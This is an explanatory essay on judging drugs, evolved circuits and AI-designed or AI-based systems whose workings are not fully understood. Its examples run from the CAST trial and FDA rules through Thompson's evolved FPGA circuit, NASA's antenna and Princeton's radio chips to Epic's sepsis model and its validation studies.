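Karakasis and colleagues describe the likely danger. Flecainide blocks the channels that let sodium into heart cells, so the electrical impulse travels more slowly. In muscle that is short of blood, a slow impulse can travel around a damaged patch and return to its starting point after the cells there have recovered. It then sets them off again and keeps circling, which makes the heart beat much too fast. The drug also weakens the heart's contractions, which might help explain why 17 patients on the drugs died of heart problems other than arrhythmia, compared with 5 on placebo.

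This explanation came after the deaths and is still uncertain. The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know why the drugs killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention a new shortage of blood to the heart and a build-up of the drug in the body as other possible contributors.

The possible benefit was also smaller than it looked. Of the 743 patients on placebo, 16 died of arrhythmia, or about 2 in 100. A drug that prevented all of those deaths would still have been harmful overall if a side effect killed 3 in 100. Studies from the early 1980s had already reported that such drugs could cause a cardiac arrest that was unusually hard to reverse, in roughly 11 per cent of patients by Holman's account. Even a fraction of that rate would have cancelled the benefit.

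The SWORD trial later tested d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel, a potassium channel, in people with weak hearts after a heart attack. This time researchers measured deaths from the start, and they stopped the trial early when 5.0 per cent of patients on the drug had died, against 3.1 per cent on placebo. Lane and Tinker point out that the trial let doctors keep raising the dose in patients whose heart tracings would now be a reason to stop. The result is therefore partly a warning about dosage.

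### Three readings of the same trial

Most doctors concluded from CAST that they should trust measured outcomes over mechanisms. Sensible Medicine credits the trial with starting the movement for evidence-based practice. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the trial to argue that doctors should rarely rely on a mechanism unless they know every step from the drug to the outcome that matters to patients, and have allowed for the body's complexity. Few drugs could meet that standard, and general anaesthetics could not.

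Another group of philosophers, whom Sung and Holman quote, think doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms. In their view, anyone who had examined the biology properly would have seen little reason to treat fewer extra beats as a sign of fewer deaths.

Holman blames the drug industry. The FDA and the companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or only extra beats, and it settled on extra beats. Leefmann, summarising Holman's later work, reports that companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, and that he prevented discussion of the critics' doubts. At a later meeting about flecainide, one researcher asked what would happen if studies showed that more people died on the drug, and a colleague replied that they could decide that once somebody had done the studies.

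Flecainide's maker, 3M, then persuaded the FDA to approve it for more patients than the agency had planned. The company published the same dosing trial six times under different lead authors. It also paid for lectures by cardiologists who favoured treating people without symptoms, a use 3M could not legally advertise. Meanwhile Roger Winkle, a cardiologist at Stanford, had found 11 serious incidents, some fatal, among his patients on encainide. Three journals rejected his paper before a fourth published it.

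Holman relies heavily on one book, Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine*, and cannot show that a panel without industry money would have decided differently. But his account explains how a disputed proxy came to look settled to an ordinary doctor who read the journals and went to the lectures, which Howick's does not. It also fits Howick's remedy better than Holman allows. A company can organise a conference or publish a paper six times, but it would struggle to explain away 63 deaths against 26. The harder problem is finding someone to pay for such a trial, as the government did here.

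Sung and Holman concede that everyone finds support for their view in a case once they know its outcome. They suggest that philosophers commit to a position in advance, and they offer aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as a test. It clears the protein amyloid from the brain, which many researchers believe contributes to the disease. Its maker, Biogen, halted two large trials when an early analysis indicated they would fail, then found on re-analysis that one of them seemed to show a benefit at the high dose. The FDA's advisers recommended rejection, with one abstention. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, reasoning that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and required a further trial to confirm it. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended that trial, citing business priorities, which left Sung and Holman's test unresolved.

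### Patients the trial never studied

Many cardiologists accept the result of CAST but think their profession applied it too widely. After the trial, flecainide's label carried a prominent warning about its use in patients who had had a heart attack. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, explain that guidelines then extended the ban to similar drugs and to almost every structural defect of the heart, including thickened muscle, although nobody had tested the drugs in patients with those defects.

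CAST's patients were unusually vulnerable. About 78 per cent joined within 30 days of their heart attack, and only about a fifth had hearts that pumped normally. More than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries. A patient today whose heart attack was years ago, and whose surgeons have restored the blood supply, is outside the range of patients CAST tested, so the trial cannot show whether flecainide is safe or dangerous for that person.

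Newer studies are encouraging but weak. In one, 9.1 per cent of patients with stable coronary disease died within three years on flecainide, against 19.3 per cent of similar patients on other rhythm drugs. But doctors chose each patient's drug, and may have given flecainide to people who were healthier in ways the researchers could not match. Another study followed 348 patients who had taken flecainide for at least a year, and found that ten-year survival was similar whether or not their arteries were narrowed. That study left out anyone the drug killed in the first year, and in CAST the harm appeared within ten months. In the largest study, patients with badly narrowed arteries did worse on flecainide and related drugs than on sotalol.

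Karakasis and colleagues say this evidence justifies further research but not yet a change in practice. They expect flecainide to be safer in some patients because of a proposed mechanism. If slow impulses are dangerous mainly where muscle is short of blood, patients without such muscle should be at less risk. This reasoning is a good way to choose whom to study next, but doctors accepted the same kind of argument in the 1980s and would need a randomised trial before acting on this one. A trial is under way, but it tests flecainide for restoring a normal rhythm in an emergency, so it will provide little evidence about years of daily use.

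### An approval system built on outcomes

For 25 years before CAST began, American law had required proof that drugs work. A 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required them to show that it was effective too, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains.

Companies test new drugs in people in stages. After finishing animal tests, a company sends the FDA a plan and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group of volunteers to work out the dose, see how the body disposes of it and look for immediate side effects. In Phases II and III, they give it to larger groups of people who have the disease to learn whether it works, while still checking its safety. The law requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA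 long took to mean at least two well-controlled Phase III trials.

Once a drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report any harm it learns of to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report it too. The FDA can order more studies, change the label or restrict who may supply the drug. Reports of harm were unlikely to reveal the danger of the heart-rhythm drugs, because a sudden death in the months after a heart attack does not seem unusual.

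Encainide and flecainide passed through this system because the law requires a drug to have the effect its maker claims, and these drugs did suppress extra beats. Outcome testing protects patients only if it measures the right outcome.

No rule requires a company to know how its drug works. Derek Lowe writes in Chemistry World that metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, went through trials, approval and its whole patent life while scientists were still arguing about its mechanism. Ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, reached pharmacies before its maker had identified the gut protein it acts on. Lowe thinks regulators are right to allow this, since what matters is that a drug is safe and effective.

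But both drugs won approval by improving a proxy measure, blood sugar in one case and cholesterol in the other. Their makers could not fully explain how they worked and did not yet have proof that patients lived longer. In 1998 a large British trial reported fewer deaths among overweight patients who took metformin than among those who relied mainly on diet. Flecainide did not improve survival, although doctors knew much more about how it worked when they began prescribing it than they had known about metformin.

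### When a known cause can replace a randomised trial

Some diseases are so rare that nobody could recruit enough patients for a trial like CAST. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft policy for such diseases, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. It lets a well-understood mechanism make up for some of the missing data, mainly for treatments that edit a faulty gene or act on the RNA copied from it.

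The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), lists five conditions. The company must identify the fault that causes the disease and aim its treatment at or near that fault. It must know how the disease progresses in untreated patients, who take the place of a placebo group. It must then confirm that the treatment reached its target and show that patients improved.

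The mechanism therefore replaces the randomised comparison, but patients still have to get better, which is a stricter requirement than encainide and flecainide had to meet. A mutation known to cause a disease is also a better target than extra heartbeats associated with death. The remaining weakness is that the FDA would accept a biological marker in place of an improvement in health if experts have established that it predicts one, and many cardiologists in the early 1980s believed they had established this about extra beats.

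Past untreated patients make a good comparison only when the disease follows a predictable course. If everyone with a condition dies by the age of two, a few treated children who are healthy at four are strong evidence that the treatment works. The outcomes of CAST's patients were much harder to predict. Nine in ten of those on the drugs survived the first year, which might have seemed a good result without a placebo group, in which more survived.

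Small trials can also miss side effects. If ten patients take a treatment and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used in the rule of three. Arnold & Porter expect the FDA to make companies keep collecting safety data after approval. The draft would also let a company rely on the mechanism to add new versions of an approved gene editor for mutations that no patient in the trial had. Regulators would then be relying on the mechanism outside the tested range, where a mistake about it would do the most harm.

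The draft is not binding. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the FDA announced a broader plan in October 2026 to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases.

### One trial or two

The FDA has also signalled that one good trial, with supporting evidence, should normally be enough to approve any new drug, including drugs for common diseases. Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then senior FDA officials, announced this in a medical journal in February 2026. The law has allowed it since 1997, and the practice was already widespread. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study.

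A second trial mainly protects against luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. But a second trial doesn't protect against a bad proxy. Flecainide did suppress extra beats, so it could have passed ten trials that measured only extra beats.

Makary and Prasad partly allowed for this. They wrote that the FDA might still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism was "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", or if the trial had measured a proxy. A company that cannot explain how its drug works may therefore have to pay for a second trial, which seems reasonable. If the concern is a doubtful proxy, one trial that counted deaths would be more useful than two that measured only the proxy.

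The policy's future is unclear. Both men have left their posts, and in July a RAPS headline, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, suggested a retreat from some of what Makary had announced. But in June the FDA issued draft guidance that supports wider use of single trials, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only with exceptionally strong results. In September their leaders argued against making one trial the default.

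### Halicin, an antibiotic candidate from a neural network

Drug developers now use AI to choose which molecules to test. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a neural network had picked out a possible antibiotic, which they named halicin. The team had trained the network on measurements of whether each of about 2,300 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then scored about 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or former drug candidates. The team tested 99 of the highest-scoring compounds in the laboratory, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing.

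Halicin stood out because its structure was unlike that of existing antibiotics. Other researchers had studied it as a treatment for diabetes. In mice it cleared infections with two dangerous bacteria, one of them a strain that resisted every antibiotic normally used against it.

The network's prediction came with no explanation, but the team soon found a probable mechanism and published it in the same paper. Bacteria get energy from a difference in acidity across their cell membrane, and halicin appears to disrupt that difference. Structures in human cells called mitochondria produce energy in a similar way, so the mechanism also suggests checking whether the drug harms them before anyone gives it to patients.

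Halicin was still at the preclinical stage in 2025, with no published trial in people. The network had shortened the search for a promising molecule, but halicin would still have to go through the same three phases of clinical trials as any other drug.

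## Evolved circuits and AI-designed radio chips

The team that found halicin could suggest a mechanism for it in the same paper, but nobody has fully explained how a small circuit that a computer produced at the University of Sussex in 1996 works. Adrian Thompson, a researcher there, let a search procedure arrange 100 components on a real chip and scored each arrangement only on what it did. The winning circuit did its job perfectly. Neural networks now help design radio chips that look just as strange, although engineers understand the physics of those chips far better.

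### Thompson's experiment

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by loading new settings into its memory. This model had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can combine them using a logical rule such as AND or OR. Eighteen bits determine what a cell does and where its output goes, so the whole circuit takes 1,800 bits, which allow about 10^542 possible circuits. No setting could damage the chip, so the computer could try any of them.

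The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second). Each tone was a square wave, a voltage that switches between low and high. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, a steady pulse against which to time the wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the waves directly. Thompson recalls in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought the task could not be done.

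The search procedure was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. It then kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones from the higher-scoring strings, often by splicing two together. It also flipped random bits in each new string, 2.7 on average. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

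The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total output during the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during the 10 kHz bursts)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its output differed greatly between the tones, whichever one produced the high voltage. Thompson didn't need a theory of the circuit, but he had to design the test carefully. He chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search stopped improving on them. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because they gave no credit for small improvements.

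Thompson's roughly 250,000 trials took five seconds each, or two to three weeks in total.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
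| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Thompson writes that some of the waveforms along the way would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital designers treat each gate as either on or off, and they follow rules that give it time to settle before its inputs change. But a gate is physically a group of transistors that amplifies a voltage and can produce values in between. The search followed none of the designers' rules, so it could use those in-between values.

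### The unconnected cells

To find out which parts mattered, Thompson traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on one. He then wrote a program that froze randomly chosen cells at a constant value and left a cell frozen if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that had to stay active.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. A circuit diagram would not show either effect, so an engineer who checked the design on paper would have removed these cells as useless.

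The freezing program also made mistakes. In one corner of the circuit, freezing each cell did too little harm for the test to detect, so the program froze them all, and the circuit became noticeably worse. Although the program's tests were already longer than those used in the original search, Thompson had to step in and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch rare spikes. Anyone who simplifies an unexplained design one step at a time could run into the same problem, because each step can pass its test while the harm adds up.

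### Other temperatures and other chips

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Although the search had used only two frequencies, the circuit's output stayed low for any tone below 1.6 kHz and high for any tone above 4.5 kHz.

Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The frequencies at which the output switched moved up or down with the temperature. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to zero, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could time the waves only against the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect the circuit to work outside its tested range.

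Thompson also loaded the final 50 designs into a different part of the same chip, where the score of the original winner fell by about 7 per cent. Another of the 50 worked best there, coming within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the search had restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Two such chips differ slightly in their delays and stray electrical properties, and the search had fitted the circuit to one of them.

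Hand-designed circuits that rely on the natural speed of their components are also sensitive in this way. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) describe loading a simple oscillator they had designed by hand, which also had no clock, onto four chips of the same model. It ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6 per cent. Digital designers usually avoid this problem by adding a clock and waiting for gates to settle, even though this makes the circuit larger.

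Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator, and their results show how little a short test can prove. The test counted pulses over one second, and the best circuit eventually earned the maximum score. When the researchers sampled its output for longer, the frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 cycles per second. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, likewise found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on temperature and the individual chip.

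Thompson's circuit also depended on a single Xilinx product, a weakness that no test of its performance could reveal. Xilinx soon stopped making the chip. According to Whitley and colleagues, manufacturers then began to encrypt the files that configure their chips, which halted this kind of research for years. A user who relied on such a circuit could not simply have bought a new chip when the old one failed.

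### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

According to Gordon and Bentley's *Evolving Hardware*, Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, spent months analysing the circuit and called the way it worked "bizarre". They particularly wanted to know whether it would keep working. Some fairly simple systems with feedback loops run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour without any outside cause. A five-second test would be very unlikely to catch this.

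They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates and drawing the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, all containing feedback loops. Whenever the input wave goes high, the gates in two of the parts settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second, and the third part holds the output steady. The wave stays high for 500 millionths of a second at 1 kHz and 50 millionths at 10 kHz, so for almost all of that time no gate changes.

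Yet within 0.2 microseconds after the wave falls, the output takes the correct value for the length of the pulse that has just ended. So something on the chip must preserve information about the pulse's length while every gate is still. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside and saw no activity, and a detector they built for extremely short pulses found none.

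The researchers never identified the effect. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour, so the cause had to be some physical property of the FPGA. They ruled out heating and several other possibilities. Their best guess was that a small stray charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell explained most of the rest. After the pulse, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. The other two parts turn the first moments of that oscillation into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts is critical, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths those signals take. When they changed the delays on these paths in a simulation, the output became unreliable, much as it had when they froze the cells.

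This partial explanation was enough to answer Thompson and Layzell's main question, which was whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after long use. They concluded that this was very unlikely, because all the gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so a disturbance in the loops during one cycle does not carry over into the next.

The finding also makes the original tests more convincing. The rule of three assumes that one use does not affect the next, which is hard to justify for a circuit full of feedback loops. Each five-second trial contained more than 27,000 cycles of the input. Because the circuit resets, those cycles are much closer to 27,000 separate tests than to one short run of a system that might go wrong later.

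But the reset cannot clear everything, because the unknown effect has to outlast it for the circuit to work. If the effect is a stray charge, it might conceivably build up over hours, and it might behave differently as the chip ages. Thompson and Layzell's argument covers sudden changes that arise within the circuit's logic, but it applies much less to slow drift. An engineer could reasonably use the circuit in a room with a steady temperature, but would have weaker grounds for leaving it outdoors for ten years. In either place, a simpler device that engineers fully understand could monitor the output and reset or replace the circuit if it failed.

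### Searching under many conditions

In his first paper, Thompson had proposed making such circuits less fragile by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design that worked on only one chip would then score lower than one that worked on all of them.

Gordon and Bentley describe how he later tried this with five chips. He listed the conditions that affected the original circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then held the five chips at the limits of the ranges he wanted to cover and continued the search from the last generation of the first experiment. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) presents this as a general strategy for making evolved circuits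 robust. The strategy cannot guarantee success, because no search can include every combination of conditions.

Thompson and Layzell's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) describes a later experiment that provided better evidence. They again scored circuits under a range of conditions, but this time they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The winning circuit used the clock, and its design behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip.

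The search had never used the simulator, so this tested the circuit under new conditions. A digital simulator leaves out stray charges and the quirks of individual chips, so a circuit that works in it probably doesn't depend on them. The original circuit had failed the same kind of check. The new one was still unconventional, with many brief signals that a human designer would normally avoid, but engineers could now study it in the simulator. Thompson and Layzell introduced both the clock and the wider range of tests, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

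Other groups found that robustness is easy to lose. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Stoica and colleagues, who took circuits that had failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures. The circuits recovered, but after 200 generations many worked less well at ordinary temperatures, where they had previously worked perfectly. Anyone who adds a new condition to a test therefore needs to keep the old ones.

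Simulators can mislead a search too. Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits entirely in simulation, and some of the designs relied on currents far too high for real components. Conversely, some circuits that Stoica's group evolved on hardware did not work in a simulator, so the group began testing some candidates in each generation in a simulator and others on hardware. When the group later designed logic gates for custom chips, it checked the finished designs across several models of the manufacturing process and a range of voltages and temperatures. Some failed, but all those that went through the full set of checks worked when the group had them made.

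Testing at a wide range of temperatures doesn't help if the test covers too few inputs. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve circuits that multiply two small numbers, but scored them on only some of the possible pairs. The search did not find a circuit that multiplied every pair correctly, even when the researchers chose a fresh sample of pairs in each generation. Two three-bit numbers have only 64 possible pairs, so testing all of them is easy. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs, where trying every combination once would take about 38 billion years at a million tests a second.

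A circuit's surroundings can also affect a test result unintentionally. In another of Layzell's experiments, a circuit that was supposed to oscillate instead passed the test by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004).

### NASA's evolved antenna

NASA used similar searches to design an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission with three satellites of about 25 kilograms each. Engineers specified that the antenna would be a single bent wire and set the performance they needed. The computer varied the wire's shape and used a simulator to predict how well each version would send and receive signals. One search adjusted a list of numbers describing the wire, and a second evolved branching instructions for building it.

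The engineers built and tested the best antenna from each search. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both performed better than the antenna a contractor had designed by hand for the mission. The first design took the computer about 10 hours, according to SpaceNews.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the requirements changed while the antennas were going through flight-qualification tests. NASA had altered the satellites' orbit, so the antennas would need to communicate in different directions, and the existing designs had passed tests for the old requirements. The engineers changed the scoring rule to match the new orbit and had a new design in less than a month. The new antenna also had to pass flight-qualification tests, which normally include shaking the hardware as a launch would and exposing it to a vacuum and to the temperatures of space.

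The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006 and operated successfully for their planned 90 days. This adds little statistical evidence about reliability, because three satellites without a failure would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above 63 per cent.

Testing before the launch gave the stronger reason to trust the antenna. An antenna like this is shaped metal with no feedback loops or memory, so engineers can measure its signal in every relevant direction and at every frequency it will use, and compare the results with the simulation. They don't need to know why a particular bend in the wire helped. The same tests would have been much less informative for Thompson's first circuit, which no simulator could reproduce.

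### The Princeton radio chips

In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published a method that uses a neural network to design parts of high-frequency radio chips. These chips handle signals that switch direction tens of billions of times a second, and are used in fast wireless networks and radar, among other things. At these frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal strongly affects how a signal passes through it. Designers usually start with familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their sizes.

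The Princeton method divides an area of the chip into a grid of tiny squares, each of which can be metal or empty. This allows shapes that no designer would draw, but there are far too many to try. A 25 by 25 grid, for example, has about 10^188 possible patterns.

Ordinary simulation software can calculate how any one pattern of metal will behave. It does this by solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, for that pattern. The most useful results are the scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes back and how much leaves at each of the others, and with what delay, at each frequency. The calculation is reliable but slow, and a search may need to compare many thousands of patterns.

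The researchers simulated a large set of patterns and trained the neural network to predict the scattering parameters directly from the picture of the metal. The trained network gives an approximate answer almost immediately, so a search algorithm can start with the behaviour an engineer wants, try many patterns, and use the predictions to keep improving the best ones. Karahan and colleagues report that this produces a design in minutes. They used it to design antennas, other passive structures and complete amplifier circuits, and had examples made and measured.

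One risk of the shortcut is that a search for the highest predicted score will tend to find patterns that the network overrates, just as Koza's search found designs that worked only in a simulator. A small average error across ordinary patterns is therefore weak evidence that the error on the winning pattern is small. An engineer can easily check the winning pattern by running the slow simulation on it, then building and measuring it. If the prediction, simulation and measurement agree, it no longer matters much how the network made its predictions.

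### Do humans understand the chips?

Sengupta said that the new structures can work better than conventional ones but that humans "cannot really understand them". The chips are still less mysterious than Thompson's circuit, because people know the laws that govern how the metal affects the signal. A simulator can apply those laws to the finished shape to calculate where the current flows and what would happen if the metal were slightly thicker or the frequency slightly higher.

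Nobody thinks Thompson's circuit broke the laws of physics either, but Thompson and Layzell did not know which physical detail of the chip mattered, so they could not include it in a simulation. They could learn how the circuit behaved at 43°C only by heating it. Engineers can calculate the effect of many such changes on a Princeton structure before they build it.

People can't explain the shape as a designer would. An engineer who designs a filter from familiar parts can say that one section blocks a certain frequency and another passes the signal on. A pattern of several hundred squares that all influence one another may have no parts with separate functions. The simulator correctly predicts how the whole pattern will behave, but its output doesn't include a simpler explanation.

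Approving a chip depends less on explaining why its design works than on knowing how it will behave across its intended range of frequencies and temperatures, and whether small manufacturing errors will spoil it. Engineers can test both through simulation and measurement. Changing the design is also easy, because an engineer who needs a slightly different frequency can run the search again.

The account would be most useful when something goes wrong. Sengupta has said the method still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct. If a conventional chip performs worse than its simulation, an engineer can start by examining a particular coil or joint they suspect. With one of the new patterns, the engineer would first have to work out which squares matter.

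## Hospital prediction systems: a sepsis alarm and a breast-screening reader

A hospital can judge an AI's predictions only by comparing many of them with what happened to the patients, whereas an engineer can check a strange-looking radio chip by calculating how its metal will behave. Epic Systems, an American software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a sepsis-warning model before outside researchers had published such a comparison. In Sweden, by contrast, researchers tested an AI reader of breast scans in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Clinicians using either system see a patient's score but cannot trace how the computer reached it.

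### How the sepsis alarm spread

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic makes the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis prediction model that reads those records and regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

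Hospitals could turn on Epic's sepsis model in software they already had, free of charge and without waiting for a regulator to review it. Epic also ran an "honor roll" that paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other upgrades, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's. By 2021, 170 customers were using Epic's model.

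Those customers had to judge the model mainly by Epic's own figures. Such models are usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

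### The Michigan test

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They took the scores it had already produced for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and checked which patients had developed sepsis. The AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients, was 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) wrongly reported this as the model being correct 63 per cent of the time. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is and on the score at which a hospital sets the alarm.

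At the score Michigan had chosen, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Of the patients with sepsis it did flag, just 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alarms.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do first, and that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have improved the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also argued, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that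 the alarm could have helped the 183 patients. That is a fair point, but nurses and doctors would have had to take thousands of other alarms seriously to find them.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, since administrators at each hospital could see the full formula. The formula was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each item in the record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. But the doctor at the bedside saw only a score, and outsiders could not read Epic's performance documents.

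Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a probable reason for the poor results. In 85 per cent of the Michigan stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to act. Records are thinner early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. But the original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well in a way nobody intended, by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

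The alarm could still be useful in the right setting. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. For half the patients, the alarm appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Epic (2021) publicised the result. The trial is better evidence of benefit than any AUROC, but it covered only one emergency department and tested the alarm together with the pharmacist. Results elsewhere varied widely. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

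### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, which makes it harder to interpret than the old formula. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it.

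The new version is better at predicting sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

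False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get more alarms than its staff could handle. The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there to about 42 per cent.

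Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new model before showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. But in 68 per cent of those encounters the patient went home from the emergency department, and most such patients are easy to tell apart from those developing sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUROC was 0.75.

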